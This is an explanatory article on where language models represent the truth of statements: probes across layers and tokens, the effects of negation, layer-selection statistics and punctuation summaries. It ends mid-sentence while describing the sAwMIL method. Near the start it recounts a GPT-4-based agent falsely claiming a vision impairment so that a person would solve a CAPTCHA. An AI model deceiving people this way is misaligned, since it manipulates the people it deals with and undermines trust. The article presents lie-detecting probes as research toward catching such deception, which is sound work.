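# Where language models represent whether a statement is true: layers, token positions and attention heads

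## Hidden states, probes and the grid of places to look

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revise that list step by step. Over the past few years, several research groups have found that a very simple classifier can use these numbers alone, without the model's written answer, to tell many true statements from false ones.

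One practical reason to study how models represent truth is that they sometimes produce falsehoods even when they appear to have the correct information. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case, documented by OpenAI, in which an agent built on GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it. A classifier that worked on the model's internal numbers might catch such a lie, but a transformer has hundreds of places to take those numbers from. A method that works well at one place can fail at another, and at some it gets nearly every answer backwards.

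### One sentence on its way through a transformer

A tokenizer first splits the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence becomes about eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The model then gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Meta's Llama 3 family, the list has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The starting vector for "Paris" is the same in every sentence, even when the word refers to Paris, Texas.

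The eight vectors now pass through 32 layers. Each layer begins with attention, which in this model consists of 32 parallel attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information between tokens. To update one position, the head gives that position and each earlier one a weight based on how well its vector matches the vector at the current position. Later positions get no weight. The head then takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold and adds a transformed version of it to the current position's vector. After attention, the feed-forward block processes each position separately, so it can transform information already at a position but cannot bring in information from another.

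Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the stream's value at one token after one layer. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. A signal that arises in layer 12 may therefore still be detectable in layer 25, which makes it harder to find where a model works something out. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

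Because information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, most positions in a sentence cannot represent whether the whole statement is true. The vectors over "The city of Paris is in" are the same whether the next word is "France" or "Peru". At "in", the model may already give "France" a high probability, but this is only a prediction, because the sentence has not yet made a claim. Only the last two of the eight tokens, "France" and the full stop, can represent whether the whole statement is true. "France" is the first position with information about both the city and the country. The full stop also marks the claim as complete, whereas after "France" the sentence might have continued with "'s oldest rival" or "and Peru".

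The layers also run in order. The attention heads in each layer take as input the hidden states from the layer below, so anything the model computes about Paris at the token "Paris" in layer 10 can reach the full stop in layer 11 at the earliest.

### How many places there are

For an eight-token sentence, a model with 32 layers produces 256 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about a million numbers in total. For the same sentence, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which has 80 layers and vectors twice as long, produces 640 hidden states, and the largest Llama 3 model, with 126 layers, produces 1,008. Layer 16 is halfway up the 32-layer model but a fifth of the way up the 80-layer one, so comparisons between models use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers.

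Even the smallest of the three also has 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward blocks, and researchers can examine the output of each before it is added to the sum. They can also combine several tokens, which is called pooling. Most studies search only part of the grid, fixing the token and varying the layer or the reverse. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of four models but only the final token, because only that position has access to the entire input.

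### Reading a hidden state with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version and found that classes became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next. They attributed this to training, which had forced the last layer to separate those classes. Language models are ordinarily trained to predict the next token, not to separate true statements from false ones, so there is no reason to assume that a truth signal keeps growing up to the last layer.

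The linear probe that Poulis and colleagues use has the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state of the statement, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, and w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The function σ converts this score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 giving one half. The weights w can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the truth direction, and the score grows as a hidden state lies further along it.

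A probe with that many weights fits its training data too easily. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements about cities, and with fewer statements than weights, a linear probe can reproduce almost any labelling, even a random one. Only its score on unseen statements counts, and they kept back 478 for this test. Chance can still inflate the best score among many probes. If no hidden state carried any signal and 256 probes made independent errors, the best would still classify around 56 per cent of 478 statements correctly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews further safeguards, such as training the same probe on a version of the network with random weights. Probes trained on these networks do surprisingly well, so the comparison is worth making.

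The usual way to choose w is logistic regression, which finds the weights that bring the probabilities as close as possible to the labels. A difference-in-means probe instead computes w directly, by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from the average hidden state of the true ones.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. In it, a hidden state has two numbers instead of 4,096. Truth adds 4 to the first number, and the city's fame adds the same amount to both.

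| Invented statement | Hidden state | Difference-in-means score | Score with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, little-known city | (4, 0) | −4 | +2 |
| True, mid-sized city | (7, 3) | +8 | +2 |
| True, famous city | (10, 6) | +20 | +2 |
| False, little-known city | (0, 0) | −20 | −2 |
| False, mid-sized city | (3, 3) | −8 | −2 |
| False, famous city | (6, 6) | +4 | −2 |

The true states average (7, 3) and the false ones (3, 3), so the difference-in-means direction is (4, 0), which is exactly what truth contributes. This direction classifies the statements only moderately well, because fame also affects the first number and puts two of the six on the wrong side of zero. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), which cancels out fame and classifies all six correctly but differs from the direction truth contributes. Marks and Tegmark make this argument for difference-in-means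 probes, which they call mass-mean probes. When the test data is of the same kind as the training data, they correct the direction by multiplying it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which tilts the boundary much as logistic regression does.

Most studies compare probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. The table contains nine such pairs. The difference-in-means score ranks eight of them correctly, for an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89. Its only error is scoring the false statement about a famous city above the true statement about a little-known one. The other score ranks all nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still classify badly if its threshold is wrong.

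An AUROC near 0, unlike one near 0.5, means that the probe scores nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, so reversing its direction would make it almost perfect. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences like the one about Paris and France and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In some of the earlier layers, the AUROC fell to about 0. A probe that had learned whether the city and country belong together would behave this way, because the negated sentence is true when they don't match.

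### Three properties called "truth"

So far, truth has meant the truth of a statement that someone else wrote and the model receives as input. Marks and Tegmark study only this case, and only simple, uncontroversial statements. Their labels are based on facts about the world, taken from a geographical database for the cities. A model can't represent whether a statement about a city's location is true if it never learned where the city is, so they chose cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. Truth still correlates with other properties. In their largest model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the truth of plain city statements correlated at 0.85 with the log probability the model gave to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model most often continues "The city of Paris is not in" with "France". Negated statements therefore help to separate what is true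 from what is likely. As Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, their data do not separate what is true from what is widely believed.

Whether a model's own answer is correct is a different property from whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark deny that a question followed by the bare answer "France" has a truth value in their sense, and Poulis and colleagues treat work on correct outputs as a parallel line of research. The relevant tokens are in the model's reply. The model itself produced any false answer there, so a probe may be responding to the model's uncertainty about the answer.

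Another sense of truth is the fact a model contradicts when a prompt tells it to lie. Marks and Tegmark give the example "Answer this question incorrectly: what country is Paris in? Paris is in Egypt". The final statement is false, but it follows the instruction correctly. When a model knows the answer and replies honestly, the fact and the reply match, so a probe's score can't show which of them the probe has detected. Researchers tell models to lie so that the two differ. However, a model that lies on instruction is obeying the prompt, and one that deceives someone for its own ends, as in the CAPTCHA case, may work differently inside.

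### Readable and used

Even if a probe separates true from false almost perfectly at the full stop in layer 14, the model's output may not depend on what the probe found. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows that hidden states correlate with a property but doesn't show whether the model uses that property in its predictions. The experiments on grammar that he reviews had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust hidden states, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues deleted grammatical properties that probes could read very well, and found that word prediction did not necessarily suffer much.

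Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with directions learned from city statements and tested on Spanish vocabulary, logistic regression reached 0.13 and difference-in-means 0.77, although the two kinds of probe had very similar accuracy on the vocabulary statements. The invented cities example shows one possible reason. Adding (4, 0) to any false state there gives the state of its true counterpart, whereas moving along (1, −1) also changes the city's fame.

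A probe's poor performance at one place also doesn't prove that the model holds no information about truth there. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that a model might encode truth in a way no single linear direction can capture, or spread it over several tokens. Researchers use probe sweeps, token comparisons and detection tests to study what can be read at a given place, and interventions such as activation patching, which swaps in a hidden state from another run, to study what the model uses. Experiments in which a model is instructed to lie can do either, depending on whether researchers only read the hidden states or also change them. A toy model is small enough for researchers to follow the signal from input to output.

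## Probes trained at every layer: how deep the truth signal appears

Researchers run a layer sweep to find out how deep inside a model the truth signal appears. They choose one token, usually the full stop at the end of a statement, and record its hidden state after every layer. They train a separate probe for each layer and test it on statements left out of its training data. Plotting the test AUROC against the layer number shows where probes begin to distinguish true statements from false ones at that token.

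The curve starts at 0.5 because the full stop has the same starting vector in every sentence, and no probe can separate identical vectors. It may then rise early and peak much later, so "the layer where truth appears" can mean either the layer where the rise begins or the layer where the curve peaks. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, so a high value at a late layer doesn't show that the model computed anything there. A rise from one layer to the next is better evidence, because it means the model has just added information to the stream or made existing information easier to read.

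### Early classifiers and pictures

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements on several topics as true or false, using the values in a language model's hidden layers as it read each statement. They always tested the network on a topic absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by learning what true statements about one subject look like. Its accuracy ranged from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on the topic. Asking the language model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave at most 56 per cent.

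According to Poulis and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Tests across layers have since shown that this kind of failure can depend on which layer the probe reads.

Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis, rather than a trained probe, to plot the hidden states of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 at various depths in its 40 layers. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the labels. A probe can detect truth even when it accounts for little of the variation, but these plots separate true and false statements only if truth is one of the main ways their hidden states differ. The plots showed no separation in the early layers. Separation emerged rapidly in the early middle layers for simple statements, and somewhat later for conjunctions of two statements.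 Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents surface features of the text and then builds more abstract ones from them.

### Recalled facts and computed answers

Poulis and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether the depth of the signal depends on what judging a statement requires. They ran a sweep across layers for each of nine tasks, six using facts about cities and three using arithmetic.

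| Task | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Recall two facts and check both | One sentence claiming both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
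| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Keep two counts over six cities | The same form as F4, with "and 1 in Greece" after "Germany" and six cities in the list |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. |

Half the statements in each task are true. In the arithmetic tasks, the false results differ from the correct ones by at most 10, so a rough estimate is often not enough to spot them.

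The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, with F0 reaching that level by layer 4. Probes for the arithmetic tasks improved much later, and at layer 12 the A1 probe still had an AUROC of only about 0.65. The signal for counting over five or six cities also appeared late and stayed weaker, with an AUROC of about 0.8 for F4.

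F3 behaves like the recall tasks even though it requires counting. But with only two cities, the model can check each one separately, as it does for F2, without keeping a running total. Poulis and colleagues therefore built versions of F4 with three and four cities to test whether list length or counting causes the difficulty. The AUROC fell as soon as the list had three cities and changed little with more, so the counting itself seems to be the obstacle.

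All the city tasks draw on the same facts, so gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain why the truth of counting statements becomes readable in later layers. Statement length may explain part of the delay, since Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their harder tasks are also longer. It can't explain all of it, because "37 + 15 = 52." is much shorter than the conjunction in F2, yet its truth becomes readable later. More likely, the model can look up where Paris is within a few layers but needs many layers to work out a sum. Poulis and colleagues cite research by Nikankin and colleagues that places arithmetic in the middle to late layers.

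Truth can be readable from hidden states even when it accounts for very little of their variation. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for 17 per cent of the variation among hidden states in F0 and 29 per cent in F2, but only about 1 per cent in A1 and F4. True and false sums in A1 still separated along that direction. Principal component analysis could easily miss a signal this small, so its plots and a probe sweep can differ on the layer where truth first appears.

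The directions also differ between tasks at the same layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, close to guessing, while a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. The model therefore held information about the truth of the F4 statements, but along a different direction. A probe trained on the arithmetic task A1 transferred much better to the recall tasks F0, F1 and F2, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Even within one model, then, there is no single layer where truth appears, because each sweep finds the depth for the kind of statement it used.

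Poulis and colleagues report the same difficulty with counting in their other three models, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion. They did not test larger models or ones trained for long reasoning. All these results are for statements presented on their own, and the directions change when the prompt asks whether the statement is correct.

### The layers where "not" reverses the score

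To check how early the model has judged a statement, Poulis and colleagues applied the F0 probe from each layer to the negated statements of F1 at the same layer. In layers 4 to 10, this produced the inverted scores mentioned earlier, with an AUROC close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on F0 in the same way did well on F1. The near-perfect result of the F0 probe at layer 4 is therefore not enough to show that the model has judged the statement by then.

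Four sentences about Paris show how a probe can be near perfect on one set and inverted on the other.

| Statement | City and country match | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | no | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | no | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | no |

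A probe that detects only the match classifies the first two statements correctly and the last two incorrectly. Marks and Tegmark call such a feature "close association", which describes the early signal better than sentence polarity, the feature that Poulis and colleagues say the early probes mainly capture. A probe that registered only the word "not" would score 0.5 on each set, because it would give every statement in the set the same value.

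In the table, a statement is true when exactly one of the two middle columns contains a "yes". No weighted sum of the two columns can express this rule, so a linear probe can't learn truth for a mixture of affirmative and negated statements if the hidden state contains only the match and the polarity separately. The model has to combine them first, and the layers where it does so are better candidates for where it computes the statement's truth than the layers where the F0 curve first rises.

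In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) had already proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation. They argue that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace of the hidden state, which has thousands of dimensions. Along the general direction in this subspace, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-dependent direction, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two directions, so it learns a mixture of both.

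Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, builds the two directions from average hidden states. Let a be the average for true affirmative statements minus the average for false affirmative ones, and let n be the same difference for negated statements. Apart from their length, the general direction g and the polarity-dependent direction p are

g = (a + n) / 2 and p = (a − n) / 2

It follows that a = g + p and n = g − p. If a layer held only the match between city and country, n would be the exact opposite of a, and g would be zero. If it held only truth, the two would be equal and p would be zero. For everything in between, multiplying out gives

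a · n = |g|² − |p|²

where |g| and |p| are the lengths of the two arrows. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements therefore point away from each other as long as p is longer. They stand at right angles when g and p are equally long, and they point the same way, at least roughly, once g is longer.

Marks and Tegmark found this sequence in their plots of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found a similar change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they computed how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states the polarity-dependent and general directions each explain. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of this variation and the general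 one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share was shrinking.

Layer 12 is also the only layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a point in a transition where the two directions happen to be equally strong, not a general property of how models represent truth. In their sweep, the truth directions for F0 to F3 change sharply in the middle layers and stay fairly similar afterwards, which supports the idea that the model converges on a final direction.

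The same numbers are also consistent with much of the original account. Bürger and colleagues mainly claimed that a model has a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, and the measurements at layer 12 confirm that a general direction exists there. A direction may also classify well while explaining little of the variation, as the arithmetic tasks show, so the general direction's share of 0.1 at layer 7 doesn't prove that truth was unreadable at that depth. Training probes at every layer on affirmative and negated statements together would settle whether it was, because those probes could not succeed by detecting the match.

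Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, support parts of both readings. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements there. The cosine between a and n, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, was −0.415, so p was still the longer arrow. A usable general direction can therefore exist while the polarity-dependent one dominates, as Bürger and colleagues would expect. But the reversal was still almost complete halfway up this model, whereas in the Llama model it had ended about a third of the way up. This suggests that the plane describes a range of layers that differs between models.

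Model size may matter too. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-13B separated true from false statements in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", while the 70-billion-parameter version separated both along a common direction. Anyone who wants a probe that also works on negated statements can read from a deeper layer or include negated statements in the training data. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the training data and kept the layer fixed, average accuracy on other datasets improved, largely because the probes did better on negated sentences about Spanish vocabulary.

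### Where the peak falls in fourteen small models

Most of the evidence so far comes from two models. In a July 2026 preprint, Vicidomini, an independent researcher, ran the same procedure on fourteen models, none larger than about 3 billion parameters. The procedure uses pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in a single content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Subtracting one sentence's hidden state from the other's removes most of what the two sentences share. The truth axis is the direction along which these differences are largest. The procedure needs labels only to decide which end of the axis means "true".

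To compare models, Vicidomini used 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements with plausible false alternatives. He defined each model's peak as the layer where the axis had the highest AUROC on unseen pairs. The table below also gives the relative depth of each peak.

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Relative depth | AUROC of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.785 |
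| Granite-1B-A400M | 24 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.777 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 26 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 0.844 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 17 | 0.53 | 0.694 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.705 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.616 |
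| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.792 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 22 | 13 | 0.59 | 0.748 |
| Granite-3B-A800M | 32 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.682 |

The fourteen peaks lie between 0.36 and 0.63 of the way through the layers. Vicidomini's text gives a range of 0.32 to 0.54, but that covers only four of the models and uses peak layers one lower than those in the full list, probably because one count starts from 0 and the other from 1. Vicidomini concludes that truth has no fixed depth. The range is indeed too wide to identify an exact layer, since it would run from about layer 12 to layer 20 in a 32-layer model. But thirteen of the peaks fall between 0.46 and 0.63, so the middle of the model is a sensible place to start looking.

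Further training does not seem to move the peak. All three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, including one specialised in code and one trained to follow instructions, peak at layer 17, and both versions of Gemma-2-2B peak at layer 12. Model family predicts the peak less reliably, because the two Llama 3.2 models peak at different relative depths, as do the two Granite models.

The material in this comparison was hard for such small models. When Vicidomini had them complete 200 CounterFact prompts, they produced the correct fact only 26 to 42 per cent of the time. This is a lower bound on what they had learned, since a model may have learned a fact but continue the sentence another way. Still, many of the pairs probably concern facts the models never learned, so peaks with an AUROC near 0.6 or 0.7, such as OLMo's, reflect a weak signal. The single axis also misses information. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B,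 it reached 0.792 on CounterFact, compared with 0.854 for a logistic probe. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the axis reached 0.938 and the probe 0.989. The logistic probe might also peak at a different layer from the axis.

The signal usually weakened quickly after the peak. In nine models, Vicidomini measured the AUROC at the peak and again three layers later, fitting a new axis each time. The AUROC fell in all nine, by 0.04 to 0.17, with the largest drop in TinyLlama (from 0.748 to 0.574). In a separate list, Gemma-2-2B's value rose from 0.715 to 0.765, but the starting value is well below that model's listed peak of 0.777.

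Other sweeps show no such decline. Poulis and colleagues could still clearly separate true from false city statements at layer 25 of 32, more than three quarters of the way up. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic probe at each layer of six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90 per cent in the middle to late layers.

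Differences in design could account for much of this disagreement. Poulis and colleagues used well-known cities and a probe free to use any direction, while Vicidomini used many obscure facts and a single axis. If truth moves to a direction that no longer dominates the differences between paired sentences, the axis will lose it, but a logistic probe may still find it. Hong and colleagues probed question prompts instead of plain statements. Each prompt gave a piece of true or false information, asked a question, and ended with "The answer is:". They read the last token, where the model is about to reply, so their probe may pick up the answer the model is preparing as well as the truth of the information it received. An answer being prepared would naturally show up in later layers.

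Hong and colleagues later used only their probes from layer 10 upward, where they judged true and false statements to be easiest to separate. Layer 10 is an eighth of the way up the 80-layer model in their set, so this cut-off includes much earlier stages of processing in that model than in the smaller ones.

### Choosing one layer from many

Researchers who want a single probe have to pick a layer. Marks and Tegmark relied on activation patching for this. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues instead chose the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

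R(ℓ) = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false)

Here, μ_true and μ_false are the average hidden states of the true and false statements at layer ℓ, and μ is the average of all of them. The numerator grows as the two averages move apart, while the denominator measures how widely the hidden states in each group scatter around that group's average. A high ratio means that truth accounts for much of the difference between hidden states at that layer.

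The ratio is quick to compute because it needs no training. But across Poulis and colleagues' nine tasks, it peaked at different layers. It also includes variation in all directions, many of which a probe doesn't need to use. At layer 25, for example, truth made up about 1 per cent of the variation among single-operation sums, which gives a low ratio even though a probe could separate true sums from false ones. And if the data contain only affirmative statements, the ratio can't distinguish a layer that represents truth from one that represents the match between city and country.

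Choosing a layer by AUROC on unseen statements avoids the problem with irrelevant variation, but not the one with affirmative data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the F0 probes were near perfect on unseen F0 statements both at layer 4 and in the middle layers. That score gives no reason to prefer the middle layers, even though the layer 4 probe gets negated statements backwards. AUROC on a different kind of statement, such as F1, is a better basis for the choice.

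Taking the best of many layers also inflates the result, because the highest of many scores is likely to be high partly by chance. Vicidomini measured the size of this effect with a permutation test on the 45 pairs of well-known facts. Each of the 200 runs randomly labeled one sentence in each pair as true, so the labels had no connection with the facts. Vicidomini then repeated the whole procedure, including the search through the layers, and recorded the best AUROC from each run.

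With shuffled labels, any one layer should score about 0.5 on average. But the best layer in each run averaged 0.588, and in 5 per cent of runs it reached 0.664 or more. A best-layer score of 0.65 in a study with 45 pairs would therefore be little evidence of a truth signal. With the correct labels, the best layer reached 0.938, which none of the 200 shuffled runs matched. The estimated probability of scoring this high by chance was 1/201, about 0.005.

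Subtracting the excess of 0.088 found with shuffled labels from the 0.938 would overcorrect, because when the signal is strong, the good layers all score high and luck raises the best score less. Researchers can get an unbiased figure by choosing the layer on one part of the data and reporting its AUROC on a separate part. Vicidomini puts the sampling error of an AUROC at about 0.022 with 250 pairs, and with 45 pairs it would be more than twice as large.

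The permutation test shows that there is a signal somewhere in the model, but it is harder to establish that the layer with the highest AUROC is really better than its neighbours. In Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC fell by only 0.038 over the three layers after the peak, or about 0.013 per layer. Errors partly cancel when comparing neighbouring layers if their AUROCs come from the same pairs, but the true peak could still lie a layer or two from the measured one.

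Probing a layer close to the best one may work nearly as well. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC rose smoothly to a single peak at layer 16. Vicidomini also tested whether a classifier using readings from all the layers would do better than the best single layer. On well-known facts it did slightly worse, at 0.923 against 0.938. On a harder mixture of statements, two versions of the classifier did better, by 0.015 and 0.019.

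## Probes compared across the tokens of a statement: last word, full stop and whole sentence

The layer sweeps on plain statements compared layers at a single token, nearly always the full stop. Researchers can also compare tokens at a single layer. As in the sentence about Paris, only the last word and the full stop come late enough to reflect whether the whole claim is true. Most studies use the full stop, which follows all of the content and is the same token in true and false statements, so any difference between the two kinds of statement at that token must come from the words before it.

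When a true and a false statement end in different words, such as "France" and "Peru", their last words have different starting vectors. A probe at the last word can use this difference, which exists before the model has computed anything.

### How a word can pass for truth

An invented dataset has five pairs of sentences, with one true and one false sentence in each pair. Four pairs are about stars and one is about Mars. A probe applied to the vectors before layer 1 has learned to give "star" a score of +1 and "planet" a score of −1.

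| Statements | Number | True | Score at the last word | Score at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun, Sirius, Vega or Polaris "is a star." | 4 | yes | +1 | 0 |
| The Sun, Sirius, Vega or Polaris "is a planet." | 4 | no | −1 | 0 |
| "Mars is a planet." | 1 | yes | −1 | 0 |
| "Mars is a star." | 1 | no | +1 | 0 |

There are 25 ways to match a true statement with a false one. At the last word, the probe ranks 16 of them correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.8, although the probe has no information about astronomy. At the full stop every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. More generally, if the true sentence ends in "star" in a fraction p of the pairs, the AUROC at the last word is

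p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

Testing on unseen statements doesn't expose the problem, because new pairs from the same source will have the same imbalance. Using each word equally often in true and false statements exposes it, because p is then one half.

CounterFact, the dataset used to compare the fourteen small models, does not specify what follows the last word, so Vicidomini had to decide whether to add a full stop. He measured both versions on six models. The AUROC at the embedding layer (the starting vectors) averaged 0.534 without the full stop, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549, and 0.500 with it. In the two-word dataset, an average of 0.534 would mean "star" was the true ending in 53.4 per cent of pairs. The excess over 0.5 is only about one and a half times the sampling error he gives for 250 pairs, and one of the six models fell below 0.5.

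The full stop made more difference to the gap in AUROC between a full linear probe and Vicidomini's single truth axis. The gap averaged 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, when it disappeared in one model and became negative in another. Someone who probed only the last word would have concluded that truth occupies a single direction in nearly every model. Vicidomini attributes this apparent simplicity to the last word itself. This may not fully explain it, because a word signal of 0.534 at the embedding layer seems weak for such a large change, and the gap can also shrink because the full probe does worse.

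Marks and Tegmark had the same problem when they plotted hidden states from the last word instead of the punctuation. The main directions of variation sometimes reflected which word it was, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. This most affects methods that look for the largest differences without using labels. A probe trained on labelled statements can ignore the "China" cluster if that cluster contains both true and false statements.

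Probing at the full stop reduces the risk that a probe learns the last word's identity instead of truth, but doesn't remove it. Attention heads can copy that identity to the full stop, so a probe in layer 15 could still learn which countries tend to appear in true statements. Only the embedding layer is certain to be free of this problem, so probes at every other layer still need balanced data.

### What commas and full stops store

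A model may gather information about a sentence at its full stop for use later in the text. It rarely needs to judge whether the sentence was true to predict the very next token, which usually begins a new sentence. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) found that models collect information about sentiment at commas, full stops and some nouns, then use it from there when processing later tokens. The paper calls this the summarization motif.

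In one experiment, Tigges and colleagues gave short stories to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each story states how two people feel about parties, for example that John hates them and Mark loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text stops at "John feels very". Tigges and colleagues measured the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. They then replaced the values that the attention heads read at certain tokens with values from a story in which the feelings were swapped. They also froze the attention weights so that attention could not shift away from the altered tokens.

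Replacing the values at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference by 38 per cent, replacing them at the commas alone reduced it by 37 per cent, and replacing both reduced it by 75 per cent. The commas contributed about as much to the answer as the phrases before them, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own.

Reliance on punctuation grew as more irrelevant text followed a statement. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each statement of preference and compared the effect of altering the full stops with the effect of altering the phrases. With no extra text, altering the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of altering the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 after 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 after 18 and 1.15 after 22.

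They also tested film reviews written by people, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction from the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half the drop from removing it at every token, even though the reviews had not been chosen to have commas at the end of a judgement.

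Sentiment is an easier case than truth. The word "hates" is negative by itself, so an attention head only has to copy its sentiment to the comma. No single word in "The city of Paris is in Peru." is false, so the model has to combine the city with the country before it can store whether the statement is true. The sentiment experiments are still relevant because they show that punctuation can hold a summary of a clause and that the model uses this summary later. Marks and Tegmark noticed similar behaviour with true and false statements when they swapped hidden states between prompts, and found that it depended more on context in their largest model.

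### Reading every token in the sentence

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe should find the informative tokens itself. They reject the assumption, made when probing at the full stop, that the truth signal reaches that token intact. They also object to labelling every statement true or false, because a model may have learned nothing about the subject. Their datasets therefore include statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate.", labelled "neither".

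Their method, sAwMIL, treats a statement as a bag of hidden states, one for each token. The label belongs to the bag, and the training has to work out which tokens justify it. For a probe that recognises true statements, the steps are:

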